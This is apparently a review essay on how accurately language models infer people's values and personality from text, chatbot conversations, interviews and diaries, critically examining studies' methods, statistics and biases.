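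An answer counted as correct if it matched a label that two other AI models had agreed on. Two people also labelled each text independently. One person's choice matched the AI label 78.1% of the time, but the two people chose the same value for only 62.4% of the texts. The people could consult definitions and examples, whereas the tested models saw only the names of the values, so a fuller prompt might improve the models' results. Wrong labels don't seem to explain many of the errors, because the tested models still averaged only 70.6% on the 611 texts where both people confirmed the label. Ordinary conversation would probably be harder to judge, because the researchers kept only texts on which the two labelling models agreed, and those tend to be clear examples.

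In about half of the errors (50.9%), the model chose a value next to the right one on Schwartz's circle. The figure would have been 24.4% if each model had made its wrong choices at random while using each label as often as it did. When a model wrongly chose a neighbouring value, it ranked the right one second or third 87.5% of the time, compared with 47.2% for more distant errors.

Confusing neighbouring values does little harm in a single remark, but it can distort a whole profile if the confusion mostly goes one way. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. Suppose Ana makes 40 remarks that express universalism and 40 that express benevolence. At these rates, a model would mislabel about 12 of the universalism remarks as benevolence and one of the benevolence remarks as universalism. With no other errors,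 it would count 51 remarks for benevolence and 29 for universalism, and more remarks wouldn't correct the imbalance.

The models also tended to mistake conformity for security and tradition for conformity. In the texts they most often misclassified, they treated concern for everyone as kindness to particular people, rule-following as a wish for the safety that rules bring, and protective measures as attempts to dominate. By contrast, they mistook stimulation for hedonism about as often as the reverse.

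Overall, the models overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. The model that judged the chats with Day erred in the same direction, possibly because the subject matter was uneven. That can't explain the errors here, because every value had the same number of texts. This gives some support to Yun and colleagues' view that models themselves lean towards openness, although these were different models reading a different language.

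### Readers who see different values

A label can also be hard to get right because readers don't agree on one. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) measured this disagreement in *Whose Values?*, using posts from X. They selected 5,211 posts from the feeds of 281 Americans, making sure to include values that rarely come up. Another 1,079 people rated 30 posts each, scoring how strongly the post expressed each of the 19 values from 0 to 6, which gave 32,370 annotations. The raters first had to complete a short training and pass a test on what the values mean.

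Even so, the raters often disagreed. One post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it thought it strongly expressed concern for all people, and nobody thought it expressed tradition, but they were divided on humility. Another post described an American football player thanking a primary school teacher. One reader thought it was about gratitude to those who inspire us, and another thought it was about the player's success.

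For each post, the researchers correlated one person's ranking of the 19 values with other rankings of the same post.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | .165 |
| Another person | .201 |
| The average of the other raters | .260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that readers agreed about | .294 |
| The trained model, adjusted to the individual reader | .334 |

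These correlations exaggerate the disagreement. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are 0. If two readers each see a single value in a post but choose neighbouring ones, their correlation is slightly negative, although they agree that the other 17 values are absent. If two readers see no values, they agree perfectly, but the correlation between two rows of zeros is undefined, so the post is left out of the average. Epstein and colleagues therefore advise using the correlations only for comparison with one another.

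On the scale from 0 to 6, individual readers' ratings were 1.11 points from the average of the other readers' ratings, while the trained model's were 0.76 points from the overall average. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a different AI labeller was also closer to the consensus than individual readers were on 4,503 of these posts. Its typical error was 1.45, compared with 1.74 for readers, on a measure that gives large errors more weight.

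A model that predicts the average reader should beat most single readers at this, because each reader has quirks that averaging removes. Among individual values, readers seemed to agree best on personal security, with an average error of only 0.41, but much of that agreement was that the value was absent. They rarely saw it in a post, and its average rating was just 0.63 even among posts that a model had picked out as expressing it.

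Some of the disagreement came from the readers' own values. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, readers who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. This resembles assumed similarity, except that readers projected their values onto a text rather than a person. Readers' politics also mattered. For example, Republicans were more likely to see hedonism, humility and concern for nature.

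To predict how a particular person would read a post, Epstein and colleagues first looked for posts that people interpret differently. In a preliminary study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts on all 19 values. Twenty-five patterns accounted for 86% of the variation in their disagreements, and for each pattern the researchers chose the question that showed it most clearly, such as how far a certain post reflects tradition. Everyone in the main study answered these 25 questions. A statistical model then combined each person's answers with the trained GPT-4o's ratings to predict how that person would rate other posts.

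Epstein and colleagues describe the result as a 66% improvement, comparing .334 with the .201 between two people. Most of the gain over the original GPT-4o came from training it on the consensus (.165 to .294), and learning about individual readers added only .04. The advantage might be smaller for a new reader, because the researchers tested the system on new posts but not on new people. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might need less training, but no single set of ratings can match every reader when readers disagree.

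Learning how each person reads posts could help Ben fill his feed with ones he thinks express kindness, but it doesn't help a model judge the people who wrote them. If Ben sees ambition everywhere because he is ambitious himself, a model that predicts his ratings perfectly will reproduce that mistake. Epstein and colleagues never measured the writers' values, so we can't learn what the writers cared about from either the readers' ratings or the models'.

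### From counting words to profiling people

Researchers were trying to infer people's values from their writing long before they could use chatbots to do it. In the simplest method, a program counts how often words from a dictionary, which lists words associated with each value, appear in a text. This takes little computing power and is easy to inspect, but it ignores context.

*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a pupil enjoys a teacher's praise and hopes to do well in an exam. The dictionary, which counts words linked to each value, missed the pupil's wish to achieve because none of its achievement words referred to that wish. It counted "goal" and "friendly", but these described the pupil's deskmate, and it counted "money" towards power. The paper's own method uses language models to break a text into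 short statements of what the writer notices or thinks and to decide whether each one supports or opposes a value, then averages the results.

Ye and colleagues ran both methods, the dictionary and the language model, on 791 blogs. For the four broad groups of values, the correlation between the two methods' scores for the same group ranged from .04 to .09. With this many blogs, a correlation has to be about .07 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, and only self-enhancement reached that. The dictionary's self-enhancement score correlated more strongly with the language model's openness score (.05) than the two openness scores did with each other (.04). Ye and colleagues consider the correlations weak but in line with theory. They seem to me too low for two measures of the same thing. The pupil's case suggests that the dictionary is the worse of the two, but nobody can tell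 how good either one is without the bloggers' own questionnaire answers.

After dictionaries and before today's chatbots, researchers used smaller language models trained on labelled examples. Van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023), in *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, trained one called BERT to recognise which values a text touches on. It scored .79, compared with .57 for a dictionary, on a 0-to-1 scale that rewards finding the values present without reporting absent ones. They then applied it to 11.4 million comments by about 19,000 Reddit users to build a profile of how often each user's comments touched on each value.

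The method assumes that people most often mention what they value most, which looks doubtful. Stimulation was one of the two most frequent values in all five political forums, although it ranks eighth of ten in Schwartz and Bardi's average across nations. This is more likely because online arguments contain a lot of language that the model associated with excitement than because Reddit users are unusually fond of novelty.

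Van der Meer and colleagues tested whether people with different values disagree more, using 100 comparisons that varied the forum, the measure of similarity and the amount of data per user. Most favoured the view that values made no difference. Six gave some support for a link, five of them in the forum about Black Lives Matter.

A second test used questionnaire scores in place of one of the two profiles in each comparison. Twenty-six people completed the 21-item PVQ and said whether they agreed with 22 Reddit comments, giving 572 judgements. The results were mostly inconclusive. The 26 people had not written any of the comments, so the study never compared a profile with the same person's own answers and can't show whether the profiles were accurate.

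Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, identified two further problems. Van der Meer and colleagues had counted mentions of a value without checking whether the writer was for or against it, and they hadn't tested their model on Reddit posts. In Borenstein and colleagues' own data, the forums that touched most on tradition included one for atheists, so counting mentions alone could make its members look traditional. The forums that touched most on conformity included some about police brutality and bad neighbours.

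Borenstein and colleagues trained one model to detect whether a value comes up and another to detect the writer's stance towards it. Three people ranked Reddit posts by their relevance to a value, and their rankings correlated .63 with one another on average. The first model's rankings correlated .51 with their combined ranking. Stance was hard even for people to judge, and two annotators reached a kappa of only .47 before they discussed their differences.

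Current chatbots can take stance and context into account without special training, and they can leave a value unrated when there is no evidence about it. Researchers have also begun to collect questionnaire answers from the people who wrote the text, as Boyd and colleagues did in 2015 and van der Meer and colleagues recommended. Koo and colleagues' study of private messages and the study with Day both did this, but with few participants.

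### Statements that people recognise as their own

*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) took 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots, an advice column or Reddit, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each. About 46 people per reply rated how similar it was to their own thoughts and also completed the PVQ. The researchers then correlated the ratings of each reply with the raters' PVQ scores for each value. This method measures cue validity without asking readers what a statement expresses.

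This measures validity directly by correlating people's agreement with a reply, which is the cue, with their own value scores. Nobody has to decide which value the reply is about. These are three of the strongest examples.

| Question | Reply, in brief | Correlation with raters' own values |
|---|---|---|
| What should I do about a friend who uses drugs? | Bring in an adult you trust, so you don't carry the burden alone | Conformity +.53, self-direction −.36 |
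| What can I do if I feel lonely? | Get back in touch with family, old friends or colleagues | Achievement +.49, tradition −.40, power +.37, benevolence −.34 |
| Which physical features do people find attractive in women? | Some people like tall women for their presence and elegance | Power +.48, universalism −.48 |

The first result makes sense, since people who value conformity may prefer to leave a serious problem to someone with authority. The second is surprising because people who agreed with the advice to call one's family tended to score lower on benevolence and tradition, the values most readers would probably say it expresses. If that result is real, a model that judged the reply by its apparent meaning would wrongly infer that these raters score higher on both.

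The correlation of .49 may be due to chance, though. With 46 raters, its 95% confidence interval runs from about .23 to .68, and the largest of many noisy correlations tend to be overestimates. Han and colleagues computed 5,200 correlations with values and kept the 549 that were statistically significant and stronger than .3 in either direction. At the usual 5% threshold, about 260 of the 5,200 would be significant by chance alone, so nearly half of those they kept could be accidental.

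The researchers point out that replies which correlated with two values in the same direction usually involved neighbouring values. This is weaker support than it seems, because people's own scores on neighbouring values tend to rise and fall together, so a reply that correlated with one by chance would tend to correlate with the other too. A better test would be to give the same replies to a new group of people and see which correlations recur.

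Han and colleagues also used this method to check labels from earlier research. They took 20 items from each of two collections, including ValueNet, which van der Meer and colleagues had used to train their model. The labels matched the values the items indicated in only 5% of cases for ValueNet and 10% for the other collection. One ValueNet item, about buying a woman gifts from Amazon Prime, was labeled universalism, but people who valued universalism were less likely to say they would do it.

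These percentages probably make the labels look worse than they are. Only 40 people rated each item, so a cue with a true correlation of .2 would have passed the test about a quarter of the time. Of the 20 ValueNet items, 11 didn't pass for any value. Still, eight of the nine that did pass indicated only values other than the labeled one, a poor result for labels based on what readers perceive.

GPT-4o had similar trouble when the researchers asked it to write replies that would appeal to people with a particular value. Only nine of 80 replies indicated the intended value. For a lonely person who values power, it suggested joining influential circles to gain status, which fits the definition of power but probably sounds like a caricature even to people who want power. A model can apparently match a value's definition without writing something that people who hold the value would agree with.

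We can learn only a limited amount about conversation from even a well-tested reply, because raters reacted to finished statements, whereas people in a chat choose what to say. Many might agree that lonely people should call old friends, but few would bring it up, and those few might have different values from the rest.

### The evidence for each kind of cue

These studies don't measure whether most cues in ordinary conversation are valid signs of a person's values. They contain more evidence about how readers and models interpret those cues. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) examined value labels for the morals of stories and found that annotators agreed most when a moral stated a value outright, and less when the moral was abstract or the story involved inner conflict. Explicit statements are therefore easier to label, but not necessarily better evidence of what the speaker values.

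*Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) uses a separate code for values that a comment doesn't express, which means no evidence rather than low importance. If someone expresses a value once and never mentions it again, the earlier rating stands, so that silence isn't treated as rejection.

In the table, "none" means that none of the studies discussed here tested that kind of cue separately against the author's own values.

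| Cue | Example | Evidence that it indicates the author's values | How readers and models interpret it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated priorities | "Family comes first for me" | Indirect: agreement with some ready-made statements correlates with people's own scores (Han and colleagues). None for priorities that people volunteer in chat | Labels agree best when the value is explicit (*Lessons Without Borders?*) |
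| Choices described | Turning down a better-paid job | Limited: 9 of 20 ValueNet items indicated some value when people said whether they would do or say them (Han and colleagues). None for choices that people describe in chat | Models can read too much into a choice, such as a cheap kebab (Yun and colleagues) |
| Topics | Posting often about religion | None | Counting topics confuses mentioning a value with supporting it (Borenstein and colleagues) |
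| Emotional reactions | Delight at a teacher's praise | None | A language model recognised achievement where a dictionary missed it, in one example (Ye and colleagues); another model mistook shame for concern about public image (Yun and colleagues) |
| Style | A modest tone, frequent apologies | None | A modest tone may have helped a model judge humility (Yun and colleagues), but politeness can be misleading (Koo and colleagues) |
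| Silence | Never mentioning national security | None | Models tend to give unmentioned values low scores unless they can answer "no data" (Koo and colleagues) |

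## Chatbots that ask questions compared with models that only read

A chatbot can ask people about subjects they haven't mentioned, which a model that only reads their words can't do. Most research on how much asking helps concerns the Big Five personality traits, which are not values. For example, a person with an anxious temperament can still value adventure more than security.

The size of a correlation for traits therefore doesn't carry over to values, and neither does a finding that one trait is easier to judge than another. The effect of the conversation probably does carry over, because in Funder's model relevant remarks have to reach a judge of either traits or values before the judge can use them. Friends and relatives also judge traits and values about equally well. The correlations below compare people on one trait at a time, so knowing what most people are like doesn't improve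 a model's results.

### Three chatbots and two kinds of user

*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) reports the main experiment, which dates from February 2024 and used GPT-4, now an old model. In the experiment, 566 Americans exchanged 15 messages each with a chatbot, then rated the conversation and completed a 60-item personality questionnaire. They knew they were talking to an AI, but not what the study was about.

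The chatbot followed one of three instructions:

- **Assessment:** have a natural conversation while working out the user's Big Five traits, and never let on.
- **Acquaintance:** get a sense of the user's character, as if meeting for the first time.
- **Assistant:** "You are a helpful assistant", and nothing more.

The researchers told some participants to talk as they would with a person they had just met, and the others to use the chatbot however they normally would. That made six conditions with about 94 people in each. GPT-4 then read every transcript three times and rated the user from 1 to 5 on each trait, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The table gives the correlation between these ratings and people's own scores, averaged across the five traits, with the lowest and highest trait in brackets.

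| Chatbot's instruction | Users told to converse | Users free to do as they liked |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | .438 (.326 to .590) | .448 (.245 to .640) |
| Acquaintance | .248 (.166 to .373) | .188 (.066 to .317) |
| Assistant | .126 (−.004 to .209) | .109 (.018 to .193) |

Averaged over both kinds of user, agreement between GPT-4's ratings and users' self-ratings was .443 for the chatbot that sought relevant information, .218 for the one that just got acquainted and .117 for the assistant. This means that if GPT-4 rated one of two random users higher on a trait, that user also had the higher self-rating about 65% of the time with the first chatbot, 57% with the second and 54% with the assistant.

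The same model scored every transcript with the same prompt, so the differences must come from what the transcripts contained. The assessing chatbot asked better questions, which brought out better evidence. It did better than the acquaintance chatbot in all ten comparisons (five traits, two kinds of user), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The instructions to users made no significant difference.

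Targeted questions helped most with extraversion, where the average correlation rose from .19 with the acquaintance chatbot to .54. They helped least with agreeableness, where it rose from .27 to .36. Perhaps people show kindness in how they write to a chatbot on any subject, but the chatbot has to ask whether they enjoy parties. This is only a guess, because each condition had so few people that the 95% confidence interval for a single correlation was often about .35 wide.

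Models that only read social media posts do clearly worse than the assessing chatbot, but about as well as or slightly better than the acquaintance chatbot, which just chats for 15 messages. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), ratings by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 based on Facebook updates had an average correlation of .29 with self-ratings. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* reports correlations of .18 to .31 for two later models, even after correction for error in the self-ratings.

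The weak result for the assistant is the most relevant to everyday use, because most chatbots behave like assistants. But it may underestimate how accurate assistants can be. Peters and colleagues point out that their participants had no real need for help, and that people who did might reveal more about their lives.

### What users noticed, and whom the model misjudged

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the assessing chatbot about 5.2 for naturalness, slightly below the acquaintance chatbot (5.5) and above the assistant (4.6). The assistant was rated highest for its answers (5.9) but got only 3.8 for its questions, while the other two got about 6 for theirs. Peters and colleagues conclude that developers can seek personality-relevant information without alienating users.

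But these users didn't know that the chatbot was assessing them, because it had been instructed to hide this. The ratings show that people may not notice an assessment, but not whether they would mind it. Users who learned afterwards that the friendly questions were part of an assessment might rate the conversation much lower.

The researchers also split the sample in two by sex, age, race, education and income, and compared the two groups' correlations each time. Only two of the 25 differences were significant. GPT-4 judged people earning under $50,000 more accurately than higher earners on conscientiousness (.24 against .06) and agreeableness (.32 against .14). These results are little evidence that accuracy differs between groups, since chance alone would produce about one significant result in 25. They are also little evidence that it is equal, because the comparisons pooled all six conditions,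 including those in which GPT-4 could barely judge anyone.

Seven of the 25 comparisons of *average error* were significant, three of them for age. GPT-4 underestimated conscientiousness by 1.18 points for people above the median age and by 0.87 for younger people. For neuroticism, the error was larger for the younger group (1.75) than for the older group (1.40). These differences would arise if older participants described themselves as more orderly and less anxious than younger ones did, and GPT-4 gave both groups similar scores.

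### Long interviews and weak agreement

The ratings in the personality study by Zhu and colleagues were repeatable but inaccurate, even though they were based on interviews, which should help a lot if asking questions helps. The study used 555 interviews about emotional and social experiences, 518 of them with complete questionnaires. Interviewees began with the events of the previous day, then talked about subjects such as coping with their work or a frightening experience. They used 2,955 words on average.

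Three models rated the participants: GPT-4.1 Mini and versions of Meta's Llama and DeepSeek. A later version of the study, *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), added GPT-5 mini. The highest correlation with self-ratings was .27, for a single questionnaire item, "tends to be lazy". The highest for a whole trait was .25, for conscientiousness. Every model's ratings for "outgoing, sociable" correlated *negatively* with people's own answers. Asking the models to reason step by step brought little improvement.

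One student had spent the week at recruitment events, group activities and meetings with friends. A model rated the student's extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, but the student rated it at 2.0. The model had treated an unusually sociable week as a sign of a sociable personality, much as the model in the study with Day treated a cheap kebab as a sign of little interest in money.

The researchers also removed common English words from the transcripts. Standard lists of these words include "not", so "I'm not outgoing" could have reached the model as a claim to be outgoing. But this can't be the main problem. In a follow-up, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (2026), Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the same interviews in conversational form, including the interviewer's questions. Its best correlation was .158, and its average across the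 five traits was almost zero.

### Why repeatability is not accuracy

The same models scored highly on another measure, consistency between runs. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 Mini three times on 50 of the interviews, shuffling the order of the segments. Agreement between runs ranged from .81 for agreeableness to 1.00 for conscientiousness, where 1 is perfect.

If a model judged sociability by counting the people someone mentions, a shy firefighter who talked about his crew would be rated outgoing every time the model read the transcript. Repeating the run can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, because it tests only whether the output varies at random, and the researchers had set that randomness low.

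Repeatability sets an upper limit on accuracy, as a questionnaire's reliability does. For extraversion, repeatability was .97, which would allow a correlation of up to .98 (the square root of .97). The correlation with self-ratings was at most .15 for any of the first three models.

Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either. With a simple prompt, the three models' ratings agreed at .54 to .76 for the traits reported. They agreed most on neuroticism, but none of their neuroticism ratings correlated above .15 with people's own scores. Presumably all three models mistook distress in a story about a frightening event for an anxious temperament.

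A more demanding check is to split what someone has said into two halves and have the model judge each separately. If the model relied on one unusual week, its two judgments would differ, but they would still match if it misread the same habit in both halves.

### A guided conversation against a questionnaire

In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot ask people questions designed to reveal their personality traits. Thirty-three people each had 20 short conversations with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, four for each of five traits. In one conversation, the chatbot first asked whether the person would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. In each conversation, it asked follow-up questions until it had enough information or the person had sent ten messages. A separate model then scored each person's 20 transcripts together. Participants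 also completed a 50-item questionnaire.

The correlations between the two sets of scores were .58 for extraversion, .46 for openness, .44 for neuroticism, .42 for conscientiousness and .38 for agreeableness. Their average, .46, is close to the average for GPT-4's assessing chatbot. With only 33 people, however, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about .30 to .77 for extraversion and from about .04 to .64 for agreeableness.

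Matšenas and colleagues describe the two methods as statistically equivalent for three traits because their average scores didn't differ significantly. That claim is too strong because, as they acknowledge, a small sample can easily miss a real difference. Equal averages also don't show how accurately a model judges individuals, since it could overrate half the participants, underrate the other half and still get the average right.

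Participants rated both sets of results about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, but their ratings of the chatbot's results varied more. Those who rated the questionnaire as accurate also tended to rate the chatbot as accurate. The Barnum effect would produce the same pattern, so the ratings may partly reflect how readily a person accepts any description of themselves.

Asking questions may make a model seem more perceptive than it is. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions, with or without clarifying questions from the assistant. When it asked questions, people felt better understood, spent less time checking its answers, and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were more likely to overlook errors in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about.

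### Thoughts spoken aloud and video diaries

The best results came from models that only read. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), Wright, Ringwald and colleagues had seven commercial models score personality from what people said, either while speaking their passing thoughts aloud or in short daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with self-reports as well as or better than several established benchmarks, including agreement between people and those who know them. The average of the models' scores agreed most closely with self-reports.

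The two samples together had just over 160 people. In its press release *Say what's on your mind*, the University of Michigan suggests that AI might understand people better than their close family and friends do. It later acknowledges that the study didn't test AI against friends' or relatives' judgements. The study compared the models with figures from earlier research on other people, so we don't know whether the participants' own friends and relatives would have done better.

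A companion study on the diary sample gives more detail, though it covers mental health problems instead of the Big Five. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), 108 people each recorded about 15 diaries, taking roughly a minute per diary to describe the day's most significant event, how they had behaved and how they had felt. Six models rated the transcripts, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

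Across five kinds of problem, the models' ratings correlated .42 on average with people's own daily reports. Earlier studies had found correlations of .43 to .45 between people and their informants. The figures aren't quite comparable, because the .42 comes from a statistical model that removes some noise by separating people's general levels from their daily ups and downs. The daily reports also covered the same days as the diaries. When Ringwald and colleagues compared the models' ratings with a questionnaire people completed at the start of the study, the average correlation fell to .28.

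That drop matters for judging values because a model may be better at recognising what someone was like over the past two weeks than what they are like in general. If Ana has spent those two weeks preparing for an exam, she will write a lot about achievement in her diary, whether or not she usually cares about it.

### Why the results differ so much

| Study | What people talked about | Self-report | Agreement |
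|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | Questions aimed at their traits | 60 items | Average .44 |
| Peters and colleagues | Getting acquainted | 60 items | Average .22 |
| Matšenas and colleagues | 20 designed questions | 50 items | Average .46 |
| Ringwald and colleagues | The day's main event, for two to three weeks | 81 items daily | Average .42 (mental health) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Stress, coping and recent events | 10 items | At most .25 for a trait |

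The short questionnaire explains some of the gap. The interview study used two items per trait, with reliability ranging from .43 for openness to .69 for conscientiousness, so even a perfect judge's ratings would correlate with the scores at only about .65 to .83. But correcting for this raises the best result only from .25 to .30, and it barely changes correlations near zero.

The topic probably matters more. Funder's example of passengers on a bus applies here, because people asked about a frightening event mostly sound frightened. The 555 interviewees came from five studies, including 103 firefighters, 61 people with multiple sclerosis and 254 people recruited after an injury or trauma. Their circumstances shaped what they talked about, and a model could easily mistake the effects of hardship for a person's character. The diarists were asked directly about their behaviour, and their entries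 covered many separate days, so one odd event counted for less.

However, the questions may not need to be about the trait being judged. Li (2026), in *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance*, scored personality from transcripts of 133 people whom a chatbot had asked about their career interests. The scores were about as valid as those from questions written to assess personality. This seems to conflict with the advantage of the assessing chatbot over the acquaintance chatbot. The reason may be that career questions make people explain what they like and why, which friendly small talk often doesn't. The detail in people's answers may matter as much as the subject. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, a study of a job-interview chatbot, found that short answers with little context limited how accurately models could score them.

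Results also depend on how researchers use a model. Wright and colleagues averaged the outputs of seven models, which cancels some of their errors. The interview study tested each model separately and used small or reduced versions. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, agreement with self-reports rose as researchers adapted the scoring more closely to the task, and it was lowest for language models with no task-specific training.

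Training greatly improved the ratings made from interviews. After Zhu and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the interviewees, it reached .72 for conscientiousness and .63 for agreeableness on the rest, though its openness ratings still failed. Correcting for the questionnaire's unreliability raises the .72 to .86, which is higher than spouses and friends reached for any value in the Polish study.

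If the five groups differed in their average scores, the model could have achieved this strong result by learning to recognise a firefighter or a first-year student and giving that group's usual score. The main results pool all five groups, so they can't rule this out. A simpler method predicted conscientiousness better when the researchers trained it on 82 people (.58) than on 414 (.48). That would be expected if the method was learning something as easy to pick up as group membership, although the researchers suggest that its untuned settings may be the cause. Testing the model within each group would show whether its accuracy depends on recognising the group.

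Finally, correlations depend on how varied the people are. If everyone in a sample is moderately anxious, even a good judge will struggle to rank them. For a judge whose errors stay the same size, one can estimate the effect of a wider spread:

new correlation = r × u ÷ √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Here r is the original correlation and u is the new sample's spread divided by the original sample's. A correlation of .30 becomes .43 when the spread is 1.5 times as wide. Ringwald and colleagues deliberately recruited people with and without a history of mental health treatment, which probably helped their models. But a narrow sample can't explain the poor results from the interviews, because the interviewees' self-ratings varied widely on every trait except openness.

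### Too generous, too harsh or too close to the middle

In the interviews, the models gave too many moderate and high scores and too few low ones, especially for agreeableness and conscientiousness, where they put nearly 300 too many people in the top category. This may be flattery, since developers train chatbots to be agreeable. But these interviewees had rated themselves unusually low on those traits, averaging 2.6 and 2.7 out of 5, while most people describe themselves as fairly kind and reliable. The high scores may instead reflect a reasonable assumption about people in general that didn't fit this group's self-ratings.

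In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 erred in the other direction, scoring people below their own ratings on every trait, by about 0.4 points for openness, 0.8 for agreeableness, 1.0 for conscientiousness, 1.2 for extraversion and 1.6 for neuroticism. Only the low neuroticism scores were flattering. Since many of these users had revealed little about themselves, GPT-4 may have given low scores where it lacked evidence, as models did with values when they could not answer "no data".

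A model can look accurate by giving ratings near the middle. Zhu and colleagues sorted scores into low, moderate and high, and counted how often a model was at most one category off. A judge who answers "moderate" for everybody would always meet that standard. Telling Llama to reason step by step pushed its ratings towards "moderate", and it then scored 100% on three traits. Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, did not exceed .11 for any model or trait.

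These biases matter mostly when a model ranks one person's values. If a model underestimated one value by 0.4 points and another by 1.6, it would often put them in the wrong order. Centring wouldn't help, because it subtracts the same number from every score.

A related bias could affect models that answer a questionnaire in the user's place, as the model did in the study with Day. *The Structure, Inflation, and Malleability In Large Language Models’ Representations* (Hu, Garcia-Arch and Korn, 2026) found that models exaggerate how much people flatter themselves when rating their own personality. Changing the prompt and giving the models real data reduced the error.

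### Asking about values

None of the studies discussed here had a chatbot ask people about their values and then checked its conclusions against the PVQ. The study with Day comes closest, but it relied on casual talk. Some of that talk revealed values without any direct question. Yun and colleagues cite a visit to a rodeo, which suggested both stimulation and tradition, and a doctoral student's guilt about work, which suggested achievement and self-direction. Other values hardly came up. Asking how someone spends religious holidays would have given the chatbot at least some evidence about tradition.

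Asking questions should help most with values that people don't mention on their own. In the diary study, people's own reports of antagonism included more immoral and impulsive behaviour than the models had found in the diaries. Ringwald and colleagues infer that people leave such behaviour out when they talk about their day but disclose it when asked. People may treat a wish for power over others the same way.

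People asked directly what matters to them would probably give the usual answers about family and friends. Matšenas and colleagues avoided a similar problem in their personality questions by asking about specific things people had done instead of what they would do in theory. A chatbot assessing values could ask about the last time two of a person's goals conflicted. If Ana had to choose between finishing a project and visiting a sick friend, her answer would show which goal she put first that time, and a follow-up question could establish whether she had any real choice.

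To test this, researchers could repeat the 2024 experiment with values in place of traits, but they should give people the questionnaire before the conversation. Peters and colleagues and Matšenas and colleagues both gave it afterwards. With values, the conversation might alter the answers. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with a language model temporarily shifts people's priorities towards personal goals. In that experiment, 200 adults gave advice on dilemmas and completed the PVQ after each one. Some discussed one of the dilemmas with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before giving their advice, while the others read a fixed AI-written response to it. If a chatbot's questions about ambition led Ana to rate achievement higher an hour later, the chatbot's estimate would match her answers partly because its questions had changed them. Completing the questionnaire a week before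 the conversation would prevent that.

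## Whether accuracy grows with longer acquaintance

Most of the studies of asking and reading gave a model one conversation or interview per person. A companion chatbot may talk with the same person for months, and many assistants now store notes from earlier chats, so they may have more evidence to judge from. Psychologists have studied human judges for decades, mostly with personality traits instead of values, and found that whether longer acquaintance improves accuracy depends on the kind of acquaintance.

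### Colleagues, parents and spouses

*An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combined 263 samples in which other people rated the personalities of more than 44,000 targets. The table shows the correlation between one judge's ratings and the target's self-ratings, averaged over the Big Five and not corrected for measurement error. It also gives the median time judge and target had known each other, in the samples that reported it.

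| Judge | Length of acquaintance | Average agreement | Lowest and highest trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse or life partner | 19 years | .45 | .40 to .50 |
| Parent or older relative | 18 years | .34 | .28 to .36 |
| Friend or dating partner | 3.3 years | .35 | .29 to .40 |
| Roommate or housemate | 7 months | .34 | .26 to .38 |
| Work colleague | 2.5 years | .20 | .14 to .24 |
| Passing acquaintance, such as a classmate | 2 months | .21 | .11 to .34 |
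| Stranger | None | .13 | .08 to .22 |

Length of acquaintance alone explains little of the difference in accuracy. Colleagues had known the people they judged almost as long as friends had, yet they did no better than people who had shared a course for a few weeks. Parents had known their children all their lives but agreed with them only about as well as friends did. Connelly and Ones suggest that parents rarely see their children among other young people, may view them too kindly, and may still picture them as small children. Many of the children were undergraduates, who may have changed a lot since leaving home.

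Connelly and Ones conclude that closeness matters much more than frequent contact. Closeness helped most with traits that don't show in public. Spouses' agreement on emotional stability was about five times that of strangers (.43 against .08), while their agreement on extraversion was a little more than twice that of strangers (.50 against .22). People don't usually tell colleagues about their self-doubt, and they tend to avoid religion and politics with anyone they don't know well. A colleague could therefore work beside someone for years without learning how much she values tradition, and a chatbot that she uses only for work could miss it too.

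Comparing different kinds of judges can't show that any one judge improved, because people may choose friends and spouses who understood them from the start. Studies that follow the same pairs over time avoid this problem. Connelly and Ones describe one by Kurtz and Sherker (2003), in which college roommates who had moved in together as strangers rated each other after two weeks and again after 15. At two weeks, agreement was about as low as between colleagues for every trait except conscientiousness. By 15 weeks, it had reached the level of friends or relatives. Roommates who got on well were no more accurate than those who didn't, so seeing someone at home every day may make up for a lack of closeness.

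### Minutes and hours

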